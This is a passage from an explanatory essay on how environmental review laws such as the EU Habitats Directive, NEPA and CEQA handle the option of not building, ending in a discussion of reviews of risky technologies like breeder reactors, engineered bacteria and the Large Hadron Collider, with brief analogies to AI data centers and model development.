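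But Article 6(4) gives developers a reason not to define their aim too narrowly. In a consultation paper on Defra's draft, the UK government (2012) pointed out that the public interest matters to the alternatives test as well as the public interest test. Suppose a port company defines its aim as "a container terminal in this bay". That excludes every other port, but the company must then argue that the public urgently needs a terminal in this bay. If it defines the aim as "enough port capacity for the region", the public interest is much easier to show, but other ports become alternatives. NEPA has no public interest test, so an agency can define its purpose narrowly without making the project harder to justify later.

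### A port refused and a river deepened

In 2004 the UK government refused Associated British Ports permission to build a container terminal at Dibden Bay, across the water from Southampton. The shore was part of a protected site for birds. Mitigation could not remove the harm to the site, so the project failed under Article 6(3) and needed an exception.

The company's case then failed on alternatives. According to Defra, the minister rejected it because the assessment had not covered facilities at other ports on the south and east coasts that could have added capacity for southern England. He did not consider a site on the Isle of Grain a credible alternative, because nobody had formally proposed to handle containers there. Because the company failed this first condition, it could not rely on the other two, however great the public interest in more trade or however good its plans for new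 habitat.

The minister refused the project, leaving the bay as it was, because someone else might supply the port capacity with less damage. He did not refuse because he preferred having no new capacity to damaging the shore. Developers often cite such substitution as a reason to go ahead, but here it helped to stop the project.

At Hamburg, by contrast, the authorities rejected every alternative to dredging the River Elbe for larger ships. They considered doing nothing and six other options, including the use of other German ports. One reason for the rejection, according to Defra, was that ships would go elsewhere, which would hurt the port economically. Ships might have used other ports in both cases, but this counted against the project at Southampton because the aim there was capacity for a region. At Hamburg the aim was capacity at one port, so the possible loss of ships to other ports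 counted in favor of the project.

A project on the River Main, in Bavaria, went through every step and was approved. The authorities wanted to deepen and widen the shipping channel along three stretches of the river. Their assessment found that the work would significantly affect two Natura 2000 sites, destroying 9,460 square meters of a priority habitat and 6,440 square meters of another protected type, so the project could not be approved under Article 6(3).

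The authorities then examined the zero option and three others. According to the Commission's guidance, the zero option "showed the importance of the river transportation objectives", so the study of not acting became part of the case for the project. They rejected one alternative because it would have harmed another Natura 2000 site and taken longer to build. They rejected a second, which would have done less ecological damage, because it would not have improved the river for shipping, one of the project's aims. They chose the third, which kept mostly to the existing riverbed.

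To show that the project served the public interest, the authorities pointed out that the Main is the only inland waterway connecting several member states to south-eastern Europe, and that this 30-kilometer stretch was a bottleneck. Because these reasons were economic and the project affected a priority habitat, Germany had to ask the Commission for an opinion, which it received in April 2013. The authorities also had to replace the lost habitat, and the Commission considered the compensation adequate.

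If the authorities had defined the aim as reducing the ecological cost of moving freight, the second alternative might have remained an option. They met the legal conditions, but the project's purpose still strongly influenced which alternatives remained, as it does under NEPA.

### Sectors that lawmakers presume to be in the public interest

Since 2022, the EU has made the public interest condition easier to meet for some kinds of project. That December, after Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, the EU's governments adopted an emergency regulation that required authorities to presume that renewable energy plants were of overriding public interest. Bankwatch, a network of environmental campaigners, welcomed faster permits for small solar installations and heat pumps but accused industry lobbyists of using the crisis to dismantle environmental law. In its *Policy brief on EU emergency regulation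 on renewables* (2022), the EEB, a federation of European environmental groups, doubted that anyone could predict how much the rule would speed up projects, because they still had to meet the other legal criteria case by case.

A 2023 revision of the Renewable Energy Directive extended the presumption until the EU reaches climate neutrality. The presumption mainly affects how authorities weigh interests. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, authorities must assess alternatives even if a law has already declared the project to be of overriding public interest. But the governments also relaxed this requirement when they extended the emergency rules. Until mid-2025, an authority could find that a renewable energy project had no alternatives if nothing else would provide the same capacity with the same technology, in a similar time and without much higher costs. Authorities therefore did not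 have to treat a solar farm as an alternative to a wind farm, which is close to Defra's position and far from the Commission's earlier one.

The EU has since extended a weaker version of this treatment to certain "strategic projects", such as mines for critical raw materials. On 10 December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed a regulation that would give such projects a common set of faster procedures. Its annex, the European Commission's *Toolbox for strategic sectors or categories* (2025), provides that these projects "shall be considered to be of public interest" but only "may be considered to have an overriding public interest", and only if they meet all the conditions of the nature directives. An authority could still find that a project was in the public interest but that this interest did not override the harm.

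The same sentence of the annex would also let authorities treat these projects as serving "public health and safety", one of the few reasons that can justify damaging a priority habitat without an opinion from the Commission. A project with mainly economic benefits might therefore avoid the need for the opinion that the River Main project required, unless courts continue to require a genuine threat to safety.

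In the December 2025 proposal, the Commission named data centers and "AI factories", which are EU-backed computing centers for AI developers, among the projects that need faster permits. But the legal text covered only projects that other EU laws define as strategic, and only if they contribute to resilience and to either decarbonization or resource efficiency. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a separate June 2026 proposal to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, would define which data centers are strategic. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a data center would count as strategic under the assessments regulation if it stood in a designated "acceleration zone" or if the Commission selected it. The firm expects no adoption before 2027 or 2028.

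The governments may not wait for that law. Their draft compromise of June 2026 directly listed data centers, AI factories and supercomputers, according to *Call for caution* (2026), a critical briefing addressed to member states. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026) reports that on 30 September they agreed on a negotiating position with an exhaustive list of strategic projects, which future EU laws could extend.

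Parliament was more divided. In June its rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, proposed dropping the idea of strategic projects. A Commission official objected that speeding up every project equally could hold back the truly strategic ones, according to Agence Europe's *MEPS seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits*. Parliament adopted its position on 25 November by 367 votes to 268, with 25 abstentions. According to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*, an AI-generated page that tracks the vote, the rapporteur abstained on her own report and the text calls for revising the Habitats Directive. As of early December 2026, Parliament and the governments still have to negotiate a final version, so no EU-wide law in force presumes that data centers are of overriding public interest.

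Opponents mostly object to the "strategic" label. Pacheco (2026), in *European Commission faces backlash over plans to fast-track polluting projects*, reported a warning from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that projects with this label could in some cases bypass standard environmental review. The annex does not go that far for Article 6(4), whose conditions would all still apply. The EEB's *Letter to ambassadors on the Regulation on speeding up environmental assessments* (2026) argues more persuasively that authorities have tended to rush assessments of projects labeled strategic under the Critical Raw Materials Act. This concern is especially relevant to data centers, because most belong to private companies, and under *Solvay* a company's new premises would rarely qualify without help from lawmakers.

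Even if a data center had to pass the full test, the authority would judge the building and the habitat beneath it, not the AI models a company trains inside. Lawmakers could in principle write an overriding interest test for those models too.

### How other laws treat not building

Most assessment laws are less demanding than Article 6, though two in the United States also limit what officials may approve.

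| Law | What officials must consider about not building | When it blocks approval on the merits |
|---|---|---|
| EU Environmental Impact Assessment Directive | A forecast of the area without the project | Never |
| Espoo Convention | A no-action alternative, "where appropriate" | Never |
| California Environmental Quality Act | A "no project" alternative | If a feasible option would substantially reduce serious harm, or if the agency cannot justify the harm that remains |
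| US Department of Transportation Act, section 4(f) | Whether it is a feasible and prudent way to avoid using a park | If such an alternative exists, or if planners have not done all they can to limit the harm |

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive applies to a much wider range of projects than the Habitats Directive. The developer must outline how the environment would probably change without the project, as far as reasonable effort allows. It must also describe the reasonable alternatives it has studied, but those need not include dropping the project. In *Holohan* (2018), the Court of Justice required developers to report the environmental effects of the main alternatives they had studied, even ones they had rejected early. A developer that never studied dropping the project would not have to report on that option. The European Commission notes that each member state decides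 which data centers need this assessment.

The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, covers projects that could cause significant harm across a border. The country planning the project must give its neighbor an assessment that describes, "where appropriate", reasonable alternatives "and also the no-action alternative". It's unclear whether "where appropriate" also qualifies the no-action alternative. The neighbor can comment on the project but can't veto it, and the country planning it must take due account of the assessment and the comments. According to *Call for caution*, the treaty's compliance body has found that extending the life of a power plant can itself require an assessment. For a plant whose license is about to expire, no action would then mean closure. US regulators took the opposite approach to old dams, treating the existing dam as the baseline.

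California's law dates from 1970 and is stricter than NEPA. A state or local agency must study a "no project" alternative in a full environmental impact report. If that alternative is best for the environment, the agency must also name the best of the others, so that readers have more to choose from than the project and nothing. The agency may not approve a project with significant harms if feasible alternatives or mitigation would substantially reduce them. To approve a project despite remaining significant harm, it must explain in a written "statement of overriding considerations" why the benefits outweigh the harm, and support that statement with substantial evidence.

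This resembles the EU's public interest test, but it is easier to pass. The benefits may be economic, social or technological, and they do not have to be "imperative". The agency weighs them itself, no higher authority has to give an opinion, and the law does not require compensation that keeps a wider network of habitats intact. A city that wants a project can usually find benefits to list, but it must state publicly that it is accepting the harm and explain why, which NEPA never required.

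Section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act of 1966 is closer to the EU's alternatives test. It bars federal approval of a road through a public park unless "no feasible and prudent alternative" exists and planners have done everything possible to limit the harm. In the late 1960s, federal officials approved a six-lane interstate through Overton Park in Memphis that would have taken 26 of the park's 342 acres. Local residents sued, and in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) the Supreme Court sent the case back for a full review of the decision.

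The officials had argued that they could weigh the park against cost, directness of route and disruption to the community. The Court observed that a route through a park will nearly always look better on those measures, because the public already owns the land and nobody lives there. Congress had therefore given parks special weight. Officials could reject an alternative as imprudent only if it presented "unique problems", such as extraordinary cost or disruption. In 1973 the Secretary of Transportation declined to approve the route because he could not find that no feasible and prudent alternative existed, and the interstate never went through the park.

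Under current federal regulations, however, an alternative is not prudent if it compromises the project so badly that proceeding would be unreasonable given the project's purpose and need. Not building the road will often fail this test. If every other route also fails, section 4(f) allows the road once planners have limited the damage, even if drivers benefit only modestly. Article 6(4) would still require the authority to show that the public needs the road more than the park.

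## Does considering no action ever change the decision?

Agencies do sometimes choose no action. In June 2024 the US Bureau of Land Management chose it for the Ambler Road, a proposed 211-mile mining road through the Brooks Range in Alaska. The bureau had approved the same road in 2020. Both of its impact statements included a no-action alternative. The second examined the harm to villages that live by hunting and fishing in more detail, but a new president had also taken office in between. In October 2025, after another change of president, President Trump ordered agencies to issue the permits. The no-action alternative gave the bureau a choice it could defend, but politics probably had a lot to do with whether the bureau chose it.

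Nobody seems to have published a national count of how often considering no action changes an agency's decision. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, found "a considerable gap" in research on NEPA's effects after five decades. One reason is that agencies kept their documents in scattered archives. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory assembled the largest public collection, which now covers about 60,000 reviews by more than 60 agencies. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), written for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, uses this collection to analyze roughly 32,000 energy reviews. In 91% of them, the agency applied a categorical exclusion, a short check for normally harmless actions, which involves no comparison with not acting. The results cover the type, timing and length of reviews, but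 not which alternative the agency chose. The collection also has limited data from some important agencies, including the Army Corps of Engineers, which decides on permits to fill wetlands.

*Compensatory Measures in European Nature Conservation Law* (Van Hoorick, 2014) reports that the European Commission had issued 20 opinions under Article 6(4), Europe's stricter rule, by March 2014. In several of them, the Commission accepted the plans for replacement habitat only if the work happened on time. The total does not separate favorable opinions from unfavorable ones, and it leaves out most uses of the exception, because only some projects that damage priority habitats or species need an opinion. A government asks for an opinion only after deciding that it wants the project, so even if every opinion were favorable, we could infer little about how many projects the rule stops. The port at Dibden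 Bay, for example, could not have been counted, because the UK government refused it before that stage.

### What a low count can hide

Suppose highway departments draw up plans for 100 roads like the one across the marsh. They drop 15 before any assessment starts because they expect the results to be bad, and another 10 partway through. Of the 75 that reach a decision, officials redesign 40 and choose no action for one. A study of final decisions would show officials choosing no action about 1% of the time. Yet 26 of the roads are never built, and 40 others do less damage than first planned.

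The numbers could be the same even if the analysis had no effect. The departments might have dropped the 25 roads because they ran out of money, and changed the other 40 to save on concrete. To learn whether the analysis made a difference, researchers have to find out why departments changed or dropped projects, which is much harder than counting decisions.

### Projects redesigned

The strongest evidence is for changes to a project's design. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, compared the original proposals for oil and gas projects in four western states with the versions in the final decisions, which did substantially less environmental harm. Most of the reduction came between the draft and final impact statements, when agencies receive and answer public comments. Other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, may explain part of it,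 but Ruple and Capone concluded that outside factors could not explain all of it.

They also found larger reductions where the impact statement covered a broader range of alternatives. This supports studying alternatives in general, but it can't isolate the effect of considering no action, because the regulations required every statement to include that alternative. Companies that expect cuts might ask for more wells than they need, which would make the reductions look bigger than they are.

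*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 impact statements from a 22-year period. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 of them and credited public comments in 69 of those. They changed the mitigation in 45 and credited comments in all 45. Agencies have some reason to overstate the role of comments, since crediting them shows that the agency listened, but the changes themselves are on record.

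Switching to a different preferred alternative was less common. The paper's summary gives the share as 11% in one place and as 21 of 104 statements, or 20%, in another. Both figures include switches from one design to another, so the share that switched to no action was at most 20%.

Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking* (2025) asks why an agency that cares little about the environment would change its plans because of a study, and points out that most government actions avoid a full impact statement. An agency can skip the full statement if it adds enough mitigation to find that the remaining effects are not significant, which gives even an unsympathetic agency a reason to reduce harm. Mandelker (2010), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, calls this the "strategy of choice" for complying with the Act. The environment may benefit, but the agency also avoids the document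 that would have examined the option of not building most fully.

Mandelker reports that most studies of NEPA's effectiveness find a moderately positive effect. In the study he considers most careful, a 1984 book on the Army Corps and the Forest Service, Serge Taylor attributed NEPA's success partly to how much autonomy and influence an agency's environmental analysts had. If an AI company assessed its own models, the effect would likewise depend partly on how much autonomy and influence its safety staff had.

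Projects are also sometimes redesigned for reasons unrelated to the review. *How Long Does It Take?*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, covers 32 solar projects that completed impact statements between 2009 and 2023. In four of them, environmental and tribal concerns raised during the review led to smaller projects. In four others, the design or the owner changed as cheaper photovoltaic panels took over the market. The developers of one, the Blythe project in California, went bankrupt a year after approval, and the new owner switched technology and asked for a smaller site. Someone who only compared the original and final designs would credit NEPA with that reduction too.

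### Projects withdrawn or never proposed

Withdrawals are harder to study. Resources for the Future counted only projects that reached a final decision, and its *Most renewable projects overcome lawsuits and move through federal review faster* notes that the US government has no central database of application status. A developer who gives up halfway can therefore be missing from the statistics. Even among the 48 solar and wind projects that completed impact statements, nine (almost a fifth) were later terminated, so their sites were left alone whatever the documents had recommended.

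Highway officials publish some evidence of reviews that stopped early, in notices withdrawing their plans to prepare an impact statement. But projects sometimes go ahead after the study is canceled. The Federal Highway Administration's *Environmental Impact Statements; National Summary of Rescinded Notices of Intent* (2013) lists the withdrawn notice for a plan to turn 142 miles of US Highway 41 in Wisconsin into an interstate, and the road became Interstate 41 two years later.

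In other cases the project was cancelled, and people disagree about whether that was good. In 1989 New York's transportation department reviewed a plan to add carpool lanes to Interstate 287 and the Tappan Zee Bridge, north of New York City. By 1995 the estimated cost had risen from $208 million to $365 million, and environmental and transit groups had organized against the plan. The state dropped it in 1997. *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* (2024), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to make building easier, treats this as a simple upgrade ruined by a long review. Opponents could reply that six years of scrutiny had stopped an expensive project that the public no longer wanted.

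The institute is more worried about projects that nobody proposes, which it calls an "invisible graveyard." Developers know that a review might take ten years or end in court, so they never apply. Its best-known warning is Cape Wind, an offshore wind farm planned for Massachusetts. The permits took eight years. The developer then won 31 of 32 lawsuits, but the project still lost its investors and customers, and he lost $100 million of his own money.

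Defenders of NEPA could claim some of these unproposed projects as successes, since a developer who expects a damning study may decide not to propose a damaging project. Neither they nor NEPA's critics can count these cases. Some of the projects may also have been built elsewhere. Zapatka and Landau cite an estimate that about 95% of US solar capacity is on private land, where most projects need no NEPA review. Some developers may have chosen private land to avoid a review, though it has other attractions.

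Why developers give up therefore matters more than how many projects are lost. If they drop the marsh road because a study shows it would do more harm than good, a bad road has been stopped, but the expense of waiting can stop any road, and it is hardest on developers with little money. Delay also keeps agencies from doing work that helps the environment, such as prescribed burns, an example from the Institute for Progress. These are small, deliberate fires that clear undergrowth from forests. While the paperwork continues, the forest is under the no-action alternative, and the undergrowth keeps building up.

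### What would show that the analysis is useless?

Studying the no-action alternative is useful only if it changes what officials or developers choose. The best test would compare similar projects that did and did not receive a serious study of not acting. If developers withdrew and redesigned projects in both groups equally often, and officials rejected them equally often, the study would have added only a public record.

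Congress created something close to this test in 2005, when it let the Bureau of Land Management approve certain oil and gas wells with new categorical exclusions. The bureau used them for about 28% of the wells it permitted nationally in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions* (Capone and Ruple, 2017) reviewed 189 decisions made at different levels of study. Full impact statements reduced harm more than short assessments or exclusions did, according to a summary by the University of Utah College of Law. This is evidence against the view that the whole process has no effect. But larger projects usually get fuller studies and have more harm to remove, and full statements differ from exclusions in many ways besides the no-action alternative.

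Since 2025, each federal agency has set its own procedures, so some may keep a full no-action analysis while others drop it. If the agencies publish enough records, researchers could better test whether the analysis changes decisions by comparing what happens to similar projects with and without it.

In *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri (2022) measured how much text agencies reuse between impact statements and concluded that agencies mostly do not treat compliance as a formality. But original text can still go unread. The Institute for Progress cites a survey in which Forest Service staff reported that the risk of a lawsuit, public controversy and political attention influenced NEPA decisions more than environmental impacts did. If that is typical, the process changes decisions mainly by giving opponents leverage, and a better forecast of the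 no-action future would matter less than who is willing to sue over it.

### How agencies weaken the option

Agencies can include no action in every document and still give it little chance of being chosen. One way is to define a purpose that only the project can meet. The landfill proposed near Joshua Tree National Park was to fill an old iron mine, and the Bureau of Land Management's stated purposes included finding a profitable use for the mine's waste, which leaving the mine alone could not do. After an appeals court rejected the statement of purpose, the project stalled. In 2013 the Los Angeles County agency that had planned to buy the site gave up, and the landfill was never built. The court had only ordered a better study, but that was enough to stop a project already short of time and money.

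Another way is to make the future without the project look bleak. Officials in North Carolina forecast growth without the Monroe bypass, a new 20-mile toll road near Charlotte, using figures that already assumed the road existed. The countryside therefore seemed likely to fill with houses either way, and the road appeared to do little extra harm. Officials also told the public, incorrectly, that the figures did not include the road. *Defining the no-action alternative for National Environmental Policy Act analyses*, an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, suggests that the meaning of no action is clear for new projects and ambiguous only for continuing ones, but these officials got it wrong for a new road.

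In *North Carolina Wildlife Federation v. North Carolina Department of Transportation* (2012), a federal appeals court invalidated the approval of a road because of an error in the environmental study. Officials corrected the study and approved the road again, and it opened in 2018.

Agencies and developers can also commit themselves before the study is finished. Regulations in force until 2025 barred agencies from committing resources before a final decision in ways that would prejudice the choice of alternatives, as Kanatas and Smith note in *The Heart of the Matter*. New York began reviewing plans to replace the Tappan Zee Bridge in 2002. In 2011 Governor Andrew Cuomo rushed a preselected design through the review and told the state to find a contractor before the impact statement was complete. A state can do this without breaking the rule, for instance by making the contract depend on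 approval. But every month of preparation makes stopping more expensive and more embarrassing. An AI developer that has bought its chips and promised investors a new model is in a similar position before anyone assesses the model.

The Institute for Progress, which reports the Tappan Zee case, blames early commitment on the threat of lawsuits. Planners who start with a fixed design have fewer alternatives to study and give opponents fewer openings to sue. Defenders of NEPA would say this is a reason to enforce the rule against early commitments. Both may be right, and stricter enforcement through the courts could make planners even more eager to settle the design in advance.

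Kanatas and Smith doubt that alternatives deserve so much attention. They argue that mitigation is the more significant part of an impact statement because it offers practical and often easy ways to reduce harm. The studies of redesign also suggest that most of the measurable benefit comes from mitigation. But mitigation isn't enough when even the least harmful version of a project is worse than taking no action.

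### Time, length and lawsuits

According to the Institute for Progress, full impact statements used to take a median of 3.5 years and an average of 4.5, and a quarter took more than six. In a letter titled *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, law professors who opposed the Act put the median at 2.2 years in 2024, 28% less than in 2020. They argued that, given this improvement, further cuts would gain little, but two years is still a long time for a company paying interest on a loan.

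The review is often only part of the wait. Resources for the Future found that solar projects took an average of 27 months to get through a full impact statement and wind projects 45 months. Of the 24 solar projects that remained active, nine either took at least four more years to start operating or had still not started after four years. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, studied 16 impact statements for federal land plans in the Mountain West and found that drafts written on an accelerated schedule were more likely to need a supplement, which took far more time than the rush had saved. The plans put stricter conditions on drilling, without a significant change in jobs or in the pace of oil and gas development.

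Congress set page limits in 2023, normally 150 pages for a full statement and 300 for an unusually complex one. Zapatka and Landau found that 35% of the energy impact statements completed since then still exceed 300 pages. Critics reasonably attribute the length to agencies adding detail to protect themselves in court. Readers may have trouble finding the case against building in such long documents.

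Reported lawsuit rates seem to conflict, mostly because people calculate them from different totals. Opponents have historically sued over fewer than 1% of the actions NEPA covers, according to the Congressional Research Service. But NEPA covers more than 100,000 actions a year, nearly all of them minor. Among projects with completed impact statements, nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects faced lawsuits, according to Resources for the Future research reported in USA Today's *Is America Done with Clean Energy?* (2025). Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* reports that lawsuits were at least partly responsible for ending three renewable projects and significantly delaying six more.

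A paper published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, estimates that there have been as many as 4,000 NEPA lawsuits since 1978. It attributes delays in hundreds or thousands of projects to injunctions, but notes that nobody knows the true number. Over four decades, 4,000 lawsuits would be about 100 a year. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported similar counts, with 94 cases in 2011 and an average of 129 a year from 2001 to 2008. The government wins most of them. Defenders say this shows that courts rarely stop a sound project, but Cape Wind's developer also won nearly all of his cases and still lost the project. The 2026 Act should reduce such losses by keeping permits in effect during most NEPA disputes.

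These costs are for NEPA as a whole. The no-action alternative probably adds little writing, because an agency needs the same forecast for its baseline. It becomes expensive when someone disputes the forecast, as happened with the Monroe bypass, or when an official chooses no action and the project's backers lose what they have already spent.

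## Has not proceeding been weighed for technologies that might cause a catastrophe?

Some new technologies have a worst outcome that nobody has seen and that would be far larger than the damage a road does to a marsh, which engineers roughly know from building many roads. US courts and agencies have had to work out how NEPA applies to several of these technologies, including a new kind of nuclear reactor, genetically engineered bacteria, a particle collider and bringing rocks back from Mars. In each case, critics wanted the government to study the dangers while it could still decide to wait or stop.

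### The breeder reactor and the right time to assess

In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission was developing a fast breeder reactor. Ordinary reactors run on uranium-235, which is rare. A breeder turns common uranium-238 into plutonium, and after about ten years it would have made enough to refuel itself and supply a second reactor of similar size. President Nixon had promised a successful demonstration by 1980. The Commission expected to spend more than $2 billion of federal money, and it predicted that by 2000 breeders would have as much generating capacity as the whole country had in the early 1970s.

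The Commission agreed that it had to prepare an impact statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant. A scientists' group argued that the Commission also had to prepare one for the program as a whole. The Commission replied that the effects of a future breeder industry were so remote that studying them would be guesswork.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), Judge Skelly Wright ruled for the scientists. He reasoned that developing a technology affects the environment much as granting a permit does, because nobody can build the plants without the technology. He added that money spent on development creates pressure to use the result. The Commission admitted that its spending on this reactor had slowed work on other technologies.

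The timing of a study can change its conclusion, as some invented figures show. Suppose a reactor program would cost $2 billion to develop, and the reactors would then bring $2.5 billion in benefits and do $1 billion of environmental harm. Before the program starts, going ahead means a net loss of $500 million. Once the government has spent the $2 billion, going ahead means a net gain of $1.5 billion, because the development money is gone either way. An accurate study would therefore favor the reactors only if it were written after the money was spent.

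A study can also come too early to be useful. Wright wrote that NEPA requires "predictions, but not prophecy", and he gave agencies four questions to weigh when deciding whether the time had come:

- How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon?
- How much meaningful information is there about its effects, and about the alternatives and their effects?
- How far is the program making commitments it can't reverse and closing off other options?
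- How severe would the environmental effects be if the technology succeeded?

For the breeder, all four answers favored writing the statement immediately. The Commission had a detailed schedule running to 1980. It had estimated the number of plants and the radioactive waste each would produce, and it expected about 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000, which would be dangerous for hundreds of years. It had even published a cost-benefit analysis that looked beyond 2000 but left out the environmental costs. Wright thought that if the Commission's forecasts were good enough to persuade Congress to pay for the program, similar forecasts were good enough for judging its environmental effects. The same argument could be made to an AI developer that gives investors confident forecasts about its next models but calls any forecast of their harms guesswork.

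Wright also expected agencies with long research programs to check regularly, perhaps every year, whether a statement was due, and to give reasons if they decided it was not. Where the effects were unknown, the agency should say so in the statement and could amend it as it learned more.

The Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) described the ruling as going significantly beyond the court's earlier decisions, because it moved attention from individual projects to the first stages of a program. But the Supreme Court limited the ruling in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a dispute about coal mining on the Great Plains. It held that an agency must prepare an impact statement only once it has made a proposal, and that judges may not use a balancing test to require one sooner. Wright's four questions are still a sensible guide to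 when a statement should be prepared, but a challenger can no longer count on a court to enforce them.

The ruling did not stop the breeder program, and the plaintiffs had not asked for an injunction. The government wrote its statement and kept planning a demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee. President Carter tried to cancel the plant in 1977 because he feared that trade in plutonium would spread nuclear weapons. Congress ended its funding in 1983, after the estimated cost had risen severalfold. The statement may have helped opponents make their case, but cost and the fear of spreading weapons seem to have mattered more.

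### Engineered bacteria on a potato field

Twelve years after the breeder case, Wright wrote the same court's opinion in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The case concerned a plan by two University of California scientists to spray potato plants with genetically altered bacteria. Some bacteria that live on leaves help frost form. The scientists had removed the gene responsible, and they hoped the altered bacteria would crowd out the natural kind and protect the crop. It would have been one of the first releases of genetically engineered organisms into the open.

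The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which oversaw work of this kind, had banned such releases in 1976. Two years later it let its director make exceptions, and in 1983 it approved the potato experiment. Opponents worried that the bacteria might spread beyond the field and displace their natural relatives over a wide area, affecting plants or even the weather.

The court found that NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria would spread. It blocked the experiment until NIH had assessed it properly, but lifted a lower court's ban on approving other releases. The judges didn't find that the experiment was dangerous, and they didn't decide whether NIH needed a full impact statement for it or for releases in general. Judge George MacKinnon complained in a separate opinion about people who use delay to oppose scientific progress.

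The scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987, after further review by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and no harm followed. An experiment with a small chance of a serious accident will usually end safely, so this result is little evidence of whether the check was worth making. MacKinnon might nevertheless have regarded the three years as wasted.

The opponents won a postponement, an option that the 1978 regulations no longer listed. Waiting may be the most useful form of not acting for an experiment like this one. The experiment was not urgent, and scientists could learn more about how the bacteria survived and spread before anyone released them.

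### A collider that no US agency controlled

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring on the French-Swiss border where physicists collide subatomic particles. CERN, the European physics laboratory, had built it with American help. According to the court in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the two men feared that collisions might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth, or start one of two runaway reactions. They argued that US agencies had to comply with NEPA before the collider could run.

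CERN's safety group had concluded that there was no basis for concern about the collider. Its main argument was that cosmic rays, many with more energy than the collider could produce, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, and the Earth is still here. The baseline, a future without the collider, therefore already included collisions of the same kind.

The courts never had to decide whether that argument was right. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* reports that the district court therefore found no "major federal action", the condition for requiring an impact statement.

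Wagner appealed and lost again, this time because he lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The Ninth Circuit gave three reasons in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010). Wagner had shown only a speculative fear of harm. The destruction of the Earth would not result from the US government's failure to write an environmental impact statement. And a ruling in his favor would not stop CERN, which was not a party to the case. By the time of the ruling, the collider had been running at high energy for several months.

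The first reason is the biggest problem for people worried about catastrophes, because a person needs a "credible threat of harm" to sue. People usually worry about such disasters because they would be so severe, even though they can't show that one is likely. The decision is not a binding precedent, and the physics strongly contradicted Wagner's claims, but someone with a better-founded fear of an unprecedented accident could face the same obstacle.

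The other two reasons are that US agencies had already delivered their share of the magnets and detectors, and that CERN could have carried on without them. The agencies would therefore have had little control over the project even if they had studied the option of not helping.

### What an agency must write about an unlikely disaster

An agency that must prepare an impact statement has to decide how much to write about unlikely disasters. Between 1978 and 1986, federal regulations required the agency to get any missing information that was essential to its choice, unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to get it. If the agency went ahead without the information, it had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm, describe the worst case, and indicate how probable that was.

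Courts enforced the rule. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), an appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers, which was studying an oil port at Galveston, Texas, to consider what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in the bay. The same year, another appeals court required the Bureau of Land Management to consider what would happen if the herbicides it sprayed on forests caused cancer, although the bureau believed they were safe.

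Critics of the worst-case rule pointed out that people can always imagine a worse case. A supertanker could lose its cargo, for example, but it could also lose it during a hurricane and next to a second supertanker. The Council on Environmental Quality accepted this criticism and dropped the rule in 1986. It also withdrew its advice on worst cases from the Forty Questions. The replacement rule still required agencies to discuss unlikely catastrophes, but only if they could base the discussion on credible scientific evidence and not on "pure conjecture".

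In *Methow Valley*, the ski resort case, the Supreme Court approved the change. The appeals court had called for a worst-case analysis of the resort's effect on mule deer, but the justices held that the council was entitled to drop the requirement for such analyses.

The old rule required an agency that knew little about a danger to write more about it, while the new rule let the agency write less, because without evidence any account of the danger might count as conjecture. This makes little difference for an oil port, since tankers have spilled oil before and engineers can estimate the damage. It matters much more for a technology with no accident record. An advantage of the new rule is that officials don't have to weigh every scenario an opponent invents.

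The newer rule is no longer in force either, nor are the rest of the council's regulations. NEPA itself requires agencies to cover the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of what they propose, but no government-wide regulation specifies whether those include a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

Agencies sometimes study such risks in detail. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012), the Energy Department assessed the risks of a direct terrorist attack, theft of a pathogen by an outsider, and theft by an insider at a planned laboratory for dangerous microbes in California. The Ninth Circuit upheld the department's conclusion that it did not need a full impact statement. Courts disagree on whether NEPA requires agencies to consider terrorist attacks. In 2009 the Third Circuit held that regulators did not have to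 consider an attack on a New Jersey nuclear plant when they renewed its license.

### Bringing Martian rocks to Earth

The most complete example is NASA's plan to bring samples back from Mars. The Perseverance rover has been sealing rock, soil and air in tubes since 2021. Another spacecraft would fetch the tubes and launch them into orbit around Mars, and a third would carry them to Earth and drop them in a capsule onto a military test range in Utah. The samples would weigh about 500 grams in total.

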